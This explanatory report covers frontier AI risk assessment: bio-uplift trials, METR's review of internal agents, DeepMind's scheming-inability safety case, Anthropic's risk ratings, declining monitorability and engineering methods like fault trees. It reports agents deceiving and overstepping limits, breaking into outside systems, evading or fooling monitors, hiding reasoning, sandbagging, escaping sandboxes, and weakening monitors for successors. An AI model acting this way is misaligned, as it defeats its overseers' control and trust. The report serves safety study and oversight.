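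AI helped much more with computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 novices on questions and problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so people who learn to use them well may gain more. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

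The difference between these trials suggests that hands-on skill was a serious obstacle in 2025 and that knowledge was becoming less of one. Neither trial tested models close to those of late 2026. Both also tested novices, while a trained biologist might already have the practical skills and need only the knowledge. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends new trials about every six months and pilot studies of experts, and notes that long trials don't fit companies' release schedules. The laboratory trial, for example, ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February.

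The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's new Beam model or the existing Kimi K3. Those using Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and the trial covered only one pathogen. Comparing a new model with an existing one measures how much assistance releasing the new model would add. If every developer judged releases this way and accepted 10% more assistance than the last model gave, ten releases would multiply the total by 2.6, even though no single release would look reckless.

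### Protections before proof in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, though it said it had not yet determined whether the model required them. Its policy at the time required this standard if a model reached a dangerous capability or if the company couldn't show that the model was far enough below it.

Evidence of uplift had become harder to dismiss. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts gained no significant uplift from Claude 3. In the company's 2025 trials, uplift was 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4. These ratios are uncertain because, according to Zhang and colleagues, earlier uplift studies were very small, some with only 8 to 10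 participants. They nevertheless say the company's results contributed to the stricter classification.

Waiting for certainty would have been a poor choice even if the model later proved harmless. Let *q* be the chance that it is dangerous enough to need the protections, *c* the cost of adding them, and *L* the loss they would prevent if it is. Adding them is worthwhile on average when

*q* × *L* > *c*.

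If misuse would cause a loss 1,000 times the cost of safeguards, a chance of misuse above 0.1% is enough to justify them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives another reason to adopt safeguards early. The company expected its coming models to be increasingly likely to need them, and it could learn to operate them before mistakes became more dangerous. GovAI likewise recommends that companies develop safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them.

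### A toy estimate of the risk

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides the route to a biological attack into a hazard (a model with dangerous knowledge), an event (the release of a weapon) and a consequence (mass injury and death). A rough estimate of what the model adds needs a number for each part of that route:

extra harm per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × harm per success.

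The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are five serious attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI. A model that makes success 1.4 times as likely adds 0.04 percentage points to each attempt's chance. If a success kills a million people on average, the model adds an expected 2,000 deaths a year. The table changes one number at a time.

| Number changed | Low and high values | Expected extra deaths per year |
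|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 to 20 | 400 to 8,000 |
| Rise in the chance of success | 0.01 to 0.3 percentage points | 500 to 15,000 |
| Deaths per success | 100 to 100 million | 0.2 to 200,000 |

The harm accounts for most of the uncertainty because it could vary a millionfold, while the other two numbers vary 20-fold and 30-fold. The average also hides how uneven the outcomes are. If 99% of successful attacks killed 100 people and 1% killed 100 million, the average would be about a million, almost all of it from the 1%. A better trial of novices would narrow the range in the middle row of the table but not the range in the bottom row.

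The formula assumes that AI doesn't change how many people try. If the model also encouraged five more attempts by making an attack seem possible, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 5 × 0.1% to 10 × 0.14%, and the expected extra deaths would be 9,000 instead of 2,000. In this example, encouraging more attempts does more harm than improving each attempt's chance of success.

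The harm from ordinary cybercrime, by contrast, is spread over many incidents, none of which would be a catastrophe by itself. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year and each success causes $1 million in losses, a model that raises the success rate by 5 percentage points would add 500 successful attacks and $500 million in damage a year. The total is large because there are many attempts, so filters and account bans address it fairly directly. The section on engineering methods covers more formal risk models.

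### Stolen weights and borrowed identities

Classifiers and account checks protect against misuse only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. A thief who copied the weights of Fable would have Mythos too, with no classifier, no monitoring and no account for Anthropic to ban. Refusal training would remain in the weights, but the thief could train the model further to remove it.

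The May 2025 protections therefore covered theft as well as misuse. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that Anthropic limited outbound traffic to stop anyone from taking all the weights. This works by exploiting the size of the file. If the weights took up a terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need nearly 12 days at a megabyte per second. The limit can't make theft impossible, but it gives staff more time to notice it.

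Anthropic designed this standard to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Four months later, it caught a state-backed group that had broken into large technology companies and government agencies. The campaign wasn't aimed at Claude's weights, as far as Anthropic reported, but the standard was not built to stop state-backed attackers, who have the most resources to steal them.

Someone can also obtain restricted abilities by stealing an account. If 150 organisations had access to a model and each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, there would be a 78% chance each year of at least one loss. A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can cut off the account once it notices the theft.

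Someone can also copy a model's abilities without stealing it, though more slowly, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and it worries that the resulting models could reach the public without suitable safeguards.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

Even perfect security gives a developer only a temporary lead. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in cybersecurity, the field where misuse is most common. The three-month figure may therefore exaggerate how soon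 attackers can match the best closed models, at least in that field.

In the toy estimate, a safeguard that blocked all the extra help from a closed model would prevent about 1,100 expected deaths over six and a half months. An open-weight model might then offer the same help to anyone, in which case the safeguard would no longer prevent the original 2,000 deaths a year. But the developer would probably have a stronger model by then, and the safeguard could still withhold that model's additional abilities.

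An open-weight developer can't monitor copies that people run on their own machines, so it has to remove dangerous abilities before release. Moonshot tried this by leaving cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. In October 2026, The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

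The removal doubled the model's failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over the previous model. Much of what makes a model good at hacking is probably general skill at programming and solving problems, which a developer can't remove without spoiling the product. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so it can't recall the copies if somebody finds a way to restore the missing ability.

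### Whether defenders gain more

The strongest reply to these worries is that defenders can use the same models. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence. From April 2026, the company gave an early Mythos model to about 150 organisations through Project Glasswing. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reported that the organisations had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems by June, an average of about 67 each. Attackers might otherwise have found these flaws first.

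Boaz Barak argues on the blog Windows on Theory that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies now neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features bring in more money than repairs. With cheap AI programmers, they would have less need to choose between the two. As an example of what is possible, Barak cites the typesetting program TeX, whose author has only fixed bugs since 1990. AI could also install updates and watch the networks of small organisations around the clock. If AI's abilities grow with computing power, defenders who have much more of it than criminals should have an advantage.

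Barak's argument is weakest in the short run, as he partly concedes, because attackers may adopt new tools first. Defenders also need time to repair the flaws they find. An organisation that has 67 critical flaws and can fix ten a month needs almost seven months, about as long as Epoch AI's estimated gap in cybersecurity. With a three-month gap, it would have fixed fewer than half. Hospitals and local governments often lack the staff to install even routine updates, and they weren't necessarily among the 150 organisations with early access. Barak suggests that many different systems could eventually share a common layer of AI protection, which would make updates easier, but if somebody found a flaw in that layer, all of those systems would be exposed at once.

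Barak is much less sure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in biology. Attackers face physical obstacles that hackers don't, including obtaining materials and producing a weapon without detection. But defenders face physical obstacles too, since someone still has to manufacture and deliver a vaccine that a model designs in a day. Given the progress of open models, Barak expects that developers won't always be able to block dangerous information, and he treats their restrictions as a way to gain time. He would use that time to work on early detection of outbreaks, rapid vaccines, better protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening makes an attack harder to carry out. The other measures reduce the deaths per attack whichever model the attacker used, and that number dominates the toy estimate.

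## AI agents at work inside the companies that build them

An AI company's classifiers and account checks hinder misuse by customers. Inside the company, staff give newer models access to code and computers that no customer can reach. Agents now write much of the company's software, run experiments and help maintain the tools that test and monitor other models. A fault in that work can do harm before the company releases anything. The fault can also remain after the agent that caused it is gone, because the company uses the same software to train and test the next model.

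Tests timed to a public release come too late for this danger. If staff have already used a model for two months by then, it could already have damaged the company's systems. In February 2026 METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, began a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, whether or not the public had access to them.

### Means, motive and opportunity

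METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents might, for example, use some of the company's processors for work nobody had assigned. A small rogue deployment might do little damage, but people can't correct agents they don't know about. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July nearly met this definition, although OpenAI had started them itself.

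METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). An agent needs all three to cause harm, so a company with weak monitoring may still be safe while its agents lack the ability to exploit it.

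The evidence on means was mixed. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies and could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR also used five other benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did much worse on tasks that called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent, the skills they would need to keep a rogue deployment going once people started looking for it.

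To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from companies' published reports, private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it had tried to hide this. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. Agents facing difficult tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

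This agrees with Boaz Barak's impression that models' failures usually relate to their assigned work. An agent could still start a rogue deployment to help with a task, perhaps by getting more computing power, but it would have less reason to keep the deployment going after the task ended.

On opportunity, METR found that companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. The most direct evidence came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, at the suggestion of an Anthropic employee. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he had to imagine that he was an evil Claude trying to launch a rogue deployment. He got past the existing monitors with modest effort.

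METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the researcher had been able to plan in private. If Anthropic had also monitored his notes and brainstorming, it would have caught him almost immediately. The companies' most capable models could not reason at length without writing it down, so a monitor could read their plans. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible, which makes it more likely to reflect what the model is doing.

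METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. But a company would have to suspect something before it began an investigation or a shutdown, and OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only after the attack had ended. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

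### What the companies could withhold

The four companies did not have the right to approve METR's report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported the main findings were removed without readers being told.

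METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good relationships with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't use the report to judge which of the four had the best monitoring.

Any company could also withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but outsiders can't tell whether another one joined and left. Silent withdrawal could make an industry look safer than it is. If half of all companies had worrying results and half of those withdrew, only a third of the remaining companies would have worrying results. Naming every participant at the start would at least reveal who had left.

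METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. It can usefully repeat the method because the method assesses a whole company at a point in time instead of a single model at release. A second round could show whether agents had become capable enough to defeat the companies' defences, if the participants and terms stayed similar enough to compare.

### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

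A developer can also make its own argument about internal risk and let outsiders examine it. Google DeepMind did this in 2025, when it argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, even if the model's aims conflicted with the company's. Arguing from inability avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's aims are good.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument and tested it with methods from other safety-critical industries. Its logic is short. Let *H* mean that the model can cause severe harm by scheming, *S* that it is as good at stealth as the best humans, and *A* that it has basic situational awareness. Then:

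- *H* requires both *S* and *A*.
- The model lacks *S* or lacks *A*.
- Therefore *H* is false.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first by comparing AI with human employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight should need similar skill to do either. It also cited earlier research on situational awareness, including Ajeya Cotra's Magma essay. For the second, DeepMind gave Gemini tasks that stood in for parts of real scheming, and the model did poorly.

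Because the second premise uses "or", the case fails only if DeepMind is wrong about both abilities. If the two judgements were independent and each had a 10% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong 1% of the time. But a single cause, such as a model that deliberately does badly on tests, could make both wrong. If such a cause accounted for half of each 10%, the chance of both being wrong would be about 5%.

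Six reviewers spent roughly a day a week for three months examining the case. They looked for defeaters, which are reasons why a step in an argument might fail. DeepMind had already listed several, including that AI can act faster than its overseers and gets more opportunities to do harm than a person.

The reviewers objected mainly to the first premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. People working under ordinary oversight caused both disasters without stealth.

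These examples only partly weaken DeepMind's case. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents, while DeepMind's text is mainly about deliberate scheming. In its diagram, however, DeepMind makes a much broader claim, as though a misaligned model could not cause severe harm by any route. The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the assumption that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm.

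The reviewers also argued that a deployed agent may need less ability than DeepMind assumed, because the company's systems supply some of that ability. A model that can't work out its situation in a test might read about it in the documents it receives at work. The reviewers described such a system as having eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve changes. DeepMind's evaluations mainly tested one of them, the language model.

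### Flaws left for a successor to exploit

A model may contribute to a catastrophe even if its safety case is correct. Barrett and colleagues describe how a current model, or staff who rely on it too much, could weaken a company's defences without causing immediate harm, and how a more capable successor could then exploit those weaknesses.

In the first of these pathways, the current model is misaligned. DeepMind uses Gemini models to write and review code, possibly including the tools that test and monitor other models. A misaligned model could introduce small flaws that reduce a monitor's coverage or make a test easier to pass. Ordinary checks would miss these flaws because the software would still do its everyday job. Months later, DeepMind would use the weakened tools to test a stronger model and then to monitor it at work.

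Small losses in a monitor's coverage can add up. If four generations of models each reduced coverage by three percentage points, a monitor that started out catching 95% of harmful actions would end up catching 83%. It would then miss more than three times as many as before, though no single change would have stood out. A later model that found one of the gaps could exploit it without sharing its predecessors' aims or knowing they had existed.

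The reviewers describe similar pathways through robotics research and through Google's cloud systems, where DeepMind trains and runs its models. In the robotics example, a model biases the data that engineers use to set safety limits, and machines that work around people later operate under those limits. Each step between the model's work and the harm makes the cause harder to trace.

In structured discussions, Barrett and colleagues rated the plausibility of all three routes as low to moderate and rising. No known incident has followed any of the routes from beginning to end. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does something similar when it designs Agent-5 to serve its own aims. The reviewers' version could take months or years and doesn't require a model as capable as Agent-4.

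Their other pathway to weaker defences doesn't require misalignment. A team first uses an agent for low-risk work such as writing documentation and unit tests. The agent does well, so the team gives it harder jobs and checks it less. Eventually it writes most of the new software, and the engineers no longer understand the system well enough to notice when something goes wrong, so they don't know when to switch the agent off, even though they still can. The reviewers call this a functional loss of control and consider it highly plausible without strong oversight.

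The growth in code makes this harder to avoid. Anthropic's code output has risen eightfold, so if the company spent the same time on review, each line would get an eighth of the attention. AI reviewers would ease the shortage, but a company that used them would be relying on AI to check AI. A company could detect some gradual weakening by testing its monitors after each change on a set of known faults that the agents cannot access.

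Employees can also cause harm more directly by giving an agent too much access. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, from April 2026, a safety researcher runs an agent in a sandbox with excessive permissions and an open internet connection. The reviewers considered this scenario moderately plausible. Anthropic's test agents had already broken into at least one outside system by then, though the company had not yet noticed, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months later. Those incidents support the early steps of the scenario, in which the agent escapes its limits and obtains valuable information, but they caused far less harm than the scenario ends with.

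### What remained of the safety case

The reviewers didn't find that Gemini could scheme. They found that the evidence supported narrower claims than the one DeepMind had made.

| Claim | Judgement of Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate support |
| Gemini lacks such stealth in real use | Weak support |
| Gemini does not reliably show the kinds of situational awareness that DeepMind tested | Moderate support |
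| Gemini lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak support |
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Not established |
| People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | An intuitive analogy with little evidence |

To weigh a test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false).

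A ratio near 1 means that the result is weak evidence about the claim. Suppose a model without stealth would fail a stealth test 95% of the time, and a model that had stealth but sometimes hid it would fail 60% of the time. The ratio is about 1.6, so someone who started out 50% confident that the model lacked stealth would be only 61% confident after seeing it fail. DeepMind had acknowledged that Gemini might be deliberately underperforming but had not ruled it out.

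The case would weaken further over time. DeepMind expected it to cover immediate successors for about four months. At the recent pace METR measured, the length of software tasks that models can complete more than doubles in that time, though their stealth abilities may improve at a different rate. Developers also have good commercial reasons to improve planning and awareness, since both make an agent more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what evidence would make it expire.

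The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which would be harsh if it was only an exploratory paper. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument so explicitly and making its evaluations public, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field. Outsiders could not have found most of the problems without that openness.

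### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic makes a broader argument about its own models. It publishes a system card with each release and says it publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic makes eight main claims about misalignment. Some concern ability, as in DeepMind's case. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also judges that known misalignment would cause little expected harm, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

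This argument could survive the failure of one claim, because the others would still limit the risk. With invented numbers, a 2% chance of hidden misalignment, a 20% chance that the model can act covertly and a 40% chance that safeguards fail give

0.02 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.16%.

But the three chances are related. A model with strong covert abilities would be better at hiding misalignment from Anthropic's tests and at evading its safeguards. If a model were certain to have those abilities, and the other two chances rose to 5% and 80%, the combined chance would be 4%, or 25 times as high. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

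In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Some of those break-ins had happened months before Anthropic found them, while it still rated the risk very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the new rating.

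Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November, presenting its assessment as an update to the August argument. Sandbox violations were much rarer than with Mythos 5, which supports the rating. Models' growing awareness that they are being tested is a reason for caution. As cheema notes, that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

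In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk remained low, but strongly disputes Anthropic's separate decision about the threshold for accelerating AI research. He thinks borderline ratings ultimately depend on impressions. In his account, the company gathers data, sees that the model is moderately more capable than the last, and decides whether that is enough to cross a threshold. He adds that this usually leads to good decisions.

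Outsiders have had some chance to check the underlying argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and expected future work to have different terms. The three outside reviews in this section gave companies different amounts of control.

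| Review | What the reviewers used | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | Withdraw silently or redact its own information |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic | The internal version of the risk report | Veto or redact the review |
| Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Mostly published documents | Comment on a draft |

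Anthropic redacted nothing from the METR review, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks. But a right of veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know from the start that the company could block unwelcome findings. DeepMind's reviewers had more freedom but could not examine the company's actual oversight. METR's pilot came closest to giving reviewers both access and independence.

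### Reasoning that monitors can no longer rely on

These assessments all depend to some extent on monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In July 2025, researchers from several companies warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the ability to read a model's reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

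In May 2026 the institute published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts to forecast how oversight might deteriorate. Jordan Taylor's personal view at the time was that existing oversight was "pretty decent", because people could usually catch models that deliberately misbehaved. But he warned that today's conditions might prove unusually easy.

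By December the decline had begun to appear in tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported some of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was for problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

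This weakens but doesn't remove the reassurance METR took from its experiment at Anthropic, because that reassurance depended on models having to write down their plans. A 40-minute mathematics problem is much shorter than the planning that a robust rogue deployment would need, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to deception. But METR tested models from February and March, before OpenAI released Astra in September.

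Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular thoughts out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The finding doesn't show how often models do this without instructions.

In another test, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

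Better behaviour could make up for weaker monitoring if the improvement is large enough. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), published after Astra's release, observed that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If agents misbehave in 2% of tasks and monitors miss 10% of those cases, misbehaviour goes undetected in 0.2% of tasks. If the rate of misbehaviour then halves but monitors miss 30% of cases, undetected misbehaviour rises to 0.3%. The company would see its recorded incidents fall from 1.8% of tasks to 0.7%, much like the reassuring chart in Holden Karnofsky's story.

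## Engineering methods for tracing how safeguards fail

A company can estimate how much misbehaviour goes undetected by multiplying how often its agents misbehave by how often its monitors miss it. The calculation is harder when several safeguards have to fail together, and harder still when they share a weakness. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have developed methods for such problems since the mid-twentieth century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to review how far these methods apply to AI.

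### Fault trees

An analyst drawing a fault tree starts with an outcome that people want to prevent, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Logic gates join the failures. Under an AND gate, every event has to happen. Under an OR gate, one is enough. For two independent events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A)] × [1 − P(B)].

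The analyst supplies the events, the gates and the probabilities. The tree then gives the probability of the final outcome and shows which combinations of failures would be enough to cause it.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions, joined by AND gates:

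- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research. For example, if each condition had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. An AI that can break out of containment is probably also hard to deter, so estimating the chance of deterrence separately would make the estimated chance of catastrophe too low.

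Lower in the tree, OR gates join the ways developers could fail to give an AI safe goals. They might not try, their theory might be wrong, they might implement it badly, or an adversary might interfere. The reversed reward in OpenAI's 2019 experiment would count as bad implementation.

Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use in some places, and labelled these "AND/OR?". One such gate joins four kinds of safety measure that people could build into the AI before it starts improving itself: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else that might help. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough for safety, the gate is an AND, and the chance that all four fail is 0.01%. If safety needs all four, the gate is an OR, and the chance that at least one fails is 34%, about 3,400 times higher.

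Their account of containment has a similar problem. They write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, but then explain that the AI gains its decisive advantage if it improves itself *and* escapes. That explanation calls for an AND gate, because the second barrier could hold after the first failed. Such a slip is at least easier to find in a tree than in a story like that of Sable or Agent-4.

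### One fault that disables every safeguard

The probabilities multiply under an AND gate only if the safeguards fail independently. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, adds a term for common-cause failure to the calculation for two barriers. With four safeguards, it becomes

P(all fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ × *q*₄,

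where *c* is the chance that one shared fault disables all four, and each *q* is the chance that a safeguard fails for reasons of its own. The table uses invented numbers, with every *q* at 10%. A challenge is any occasion on which something dangerous would get through unless at least one safeguard worked.

| | No shared fault | Shared fault in 2% of challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all four fail in one challenge | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
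| Chance of at least one total failure in 100 challenges | 1% | 87% |
| Challenges needed for a 95% chance of seeing a total failure | About 30,000 | About 150 |

Once safeguards share a fault, improving them individually hardly helps. Halving each *q* to 5% would make total failure 16 times rarer if there were no shared fault, but with the fault the rate would stay at about one in 50. Adding a fifth safeguard with the same fault would help just as little. If the fifth safeguard didn't have the fault and failed 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, it would cut the rate to about one in 500.

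A company that tested its four safeguards one at a time would probably miss the fault they share. Each safeguard would fail in 11.8% of challenges instead of 10%, and a few hundred tests could easily fail to show that difference. Testing all four together would reveal the fault much sooner, provided that the tests trigger it. They won't trigger it if the fault is a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

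Experiments give good reason to expect shared faults in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult cases. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and also found many shared failures. Using more varied models helped, but the failures were still far from independent. Other research that the paper cites found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

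This weakens Boaz Barak's hope that several AI monitors could watch one another. If every monitor misses the same 5% of faults, adding similar monitors can't reduce the share missed below 5%. Monitors that use different evidence should do better, as Anthropic found when it hid Claude Mythos 5's reasoning from one monitor.

Training methods can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for aligning AI against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: feedback from people, feedback from AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. The same five conditions threaten all three:

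- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- early deception by the model
- emergent misalignment
- tasks that are nearly as hard to judge as to do
- alignment training that carries over badly to new situations

The expensive techniques, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an AI that answers questions but pursues no goals, had the fewest shared weaknesses. Dung and Mai also favour combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with directly adjusting a model's internal representations, because few of the conditions could make both fail.

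Their comparison rests on reasoning rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. It also contains at least one inconsistency. Their table lists iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. Even so, asking which conditions would defeat several techniques at once is more informative than counting the techniques a company uses.

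### Stopping a test, analysed with STPA

A fault tree works best for parts that break. Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended, and an analyst who lists only broken parts will miss them. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of later work by Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst describes who controls what and works out how each control action could lead to harm. This produces a list of dangerous situations and the rules that would prevent them, but no estimate of how likely those situations are.

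STPA can be applied, for example, to the decision to stop an evaluation run in which AI agents practise attacking computers. The analysis begins with the losses to prevent, such as damage to another company's systems, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as agents acting outside their sandbox. The next step is to map the control structure. The on-call staff are the controller, the agents and their sandbox are the controlled process, and software that can end the run carries out the staff's orders. Monitors and alerts provide feedback. The staff also have a process model, the STPA term for their own idea of what the agents are doing.

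The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which come in four kinds. The last step is to work out the scenarios that could cause them.

| What goes wrong | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff don't stop the run when they should | Agents have left the sandbox, but the test continues | Staff take the alert for normal activity in a hacking test |
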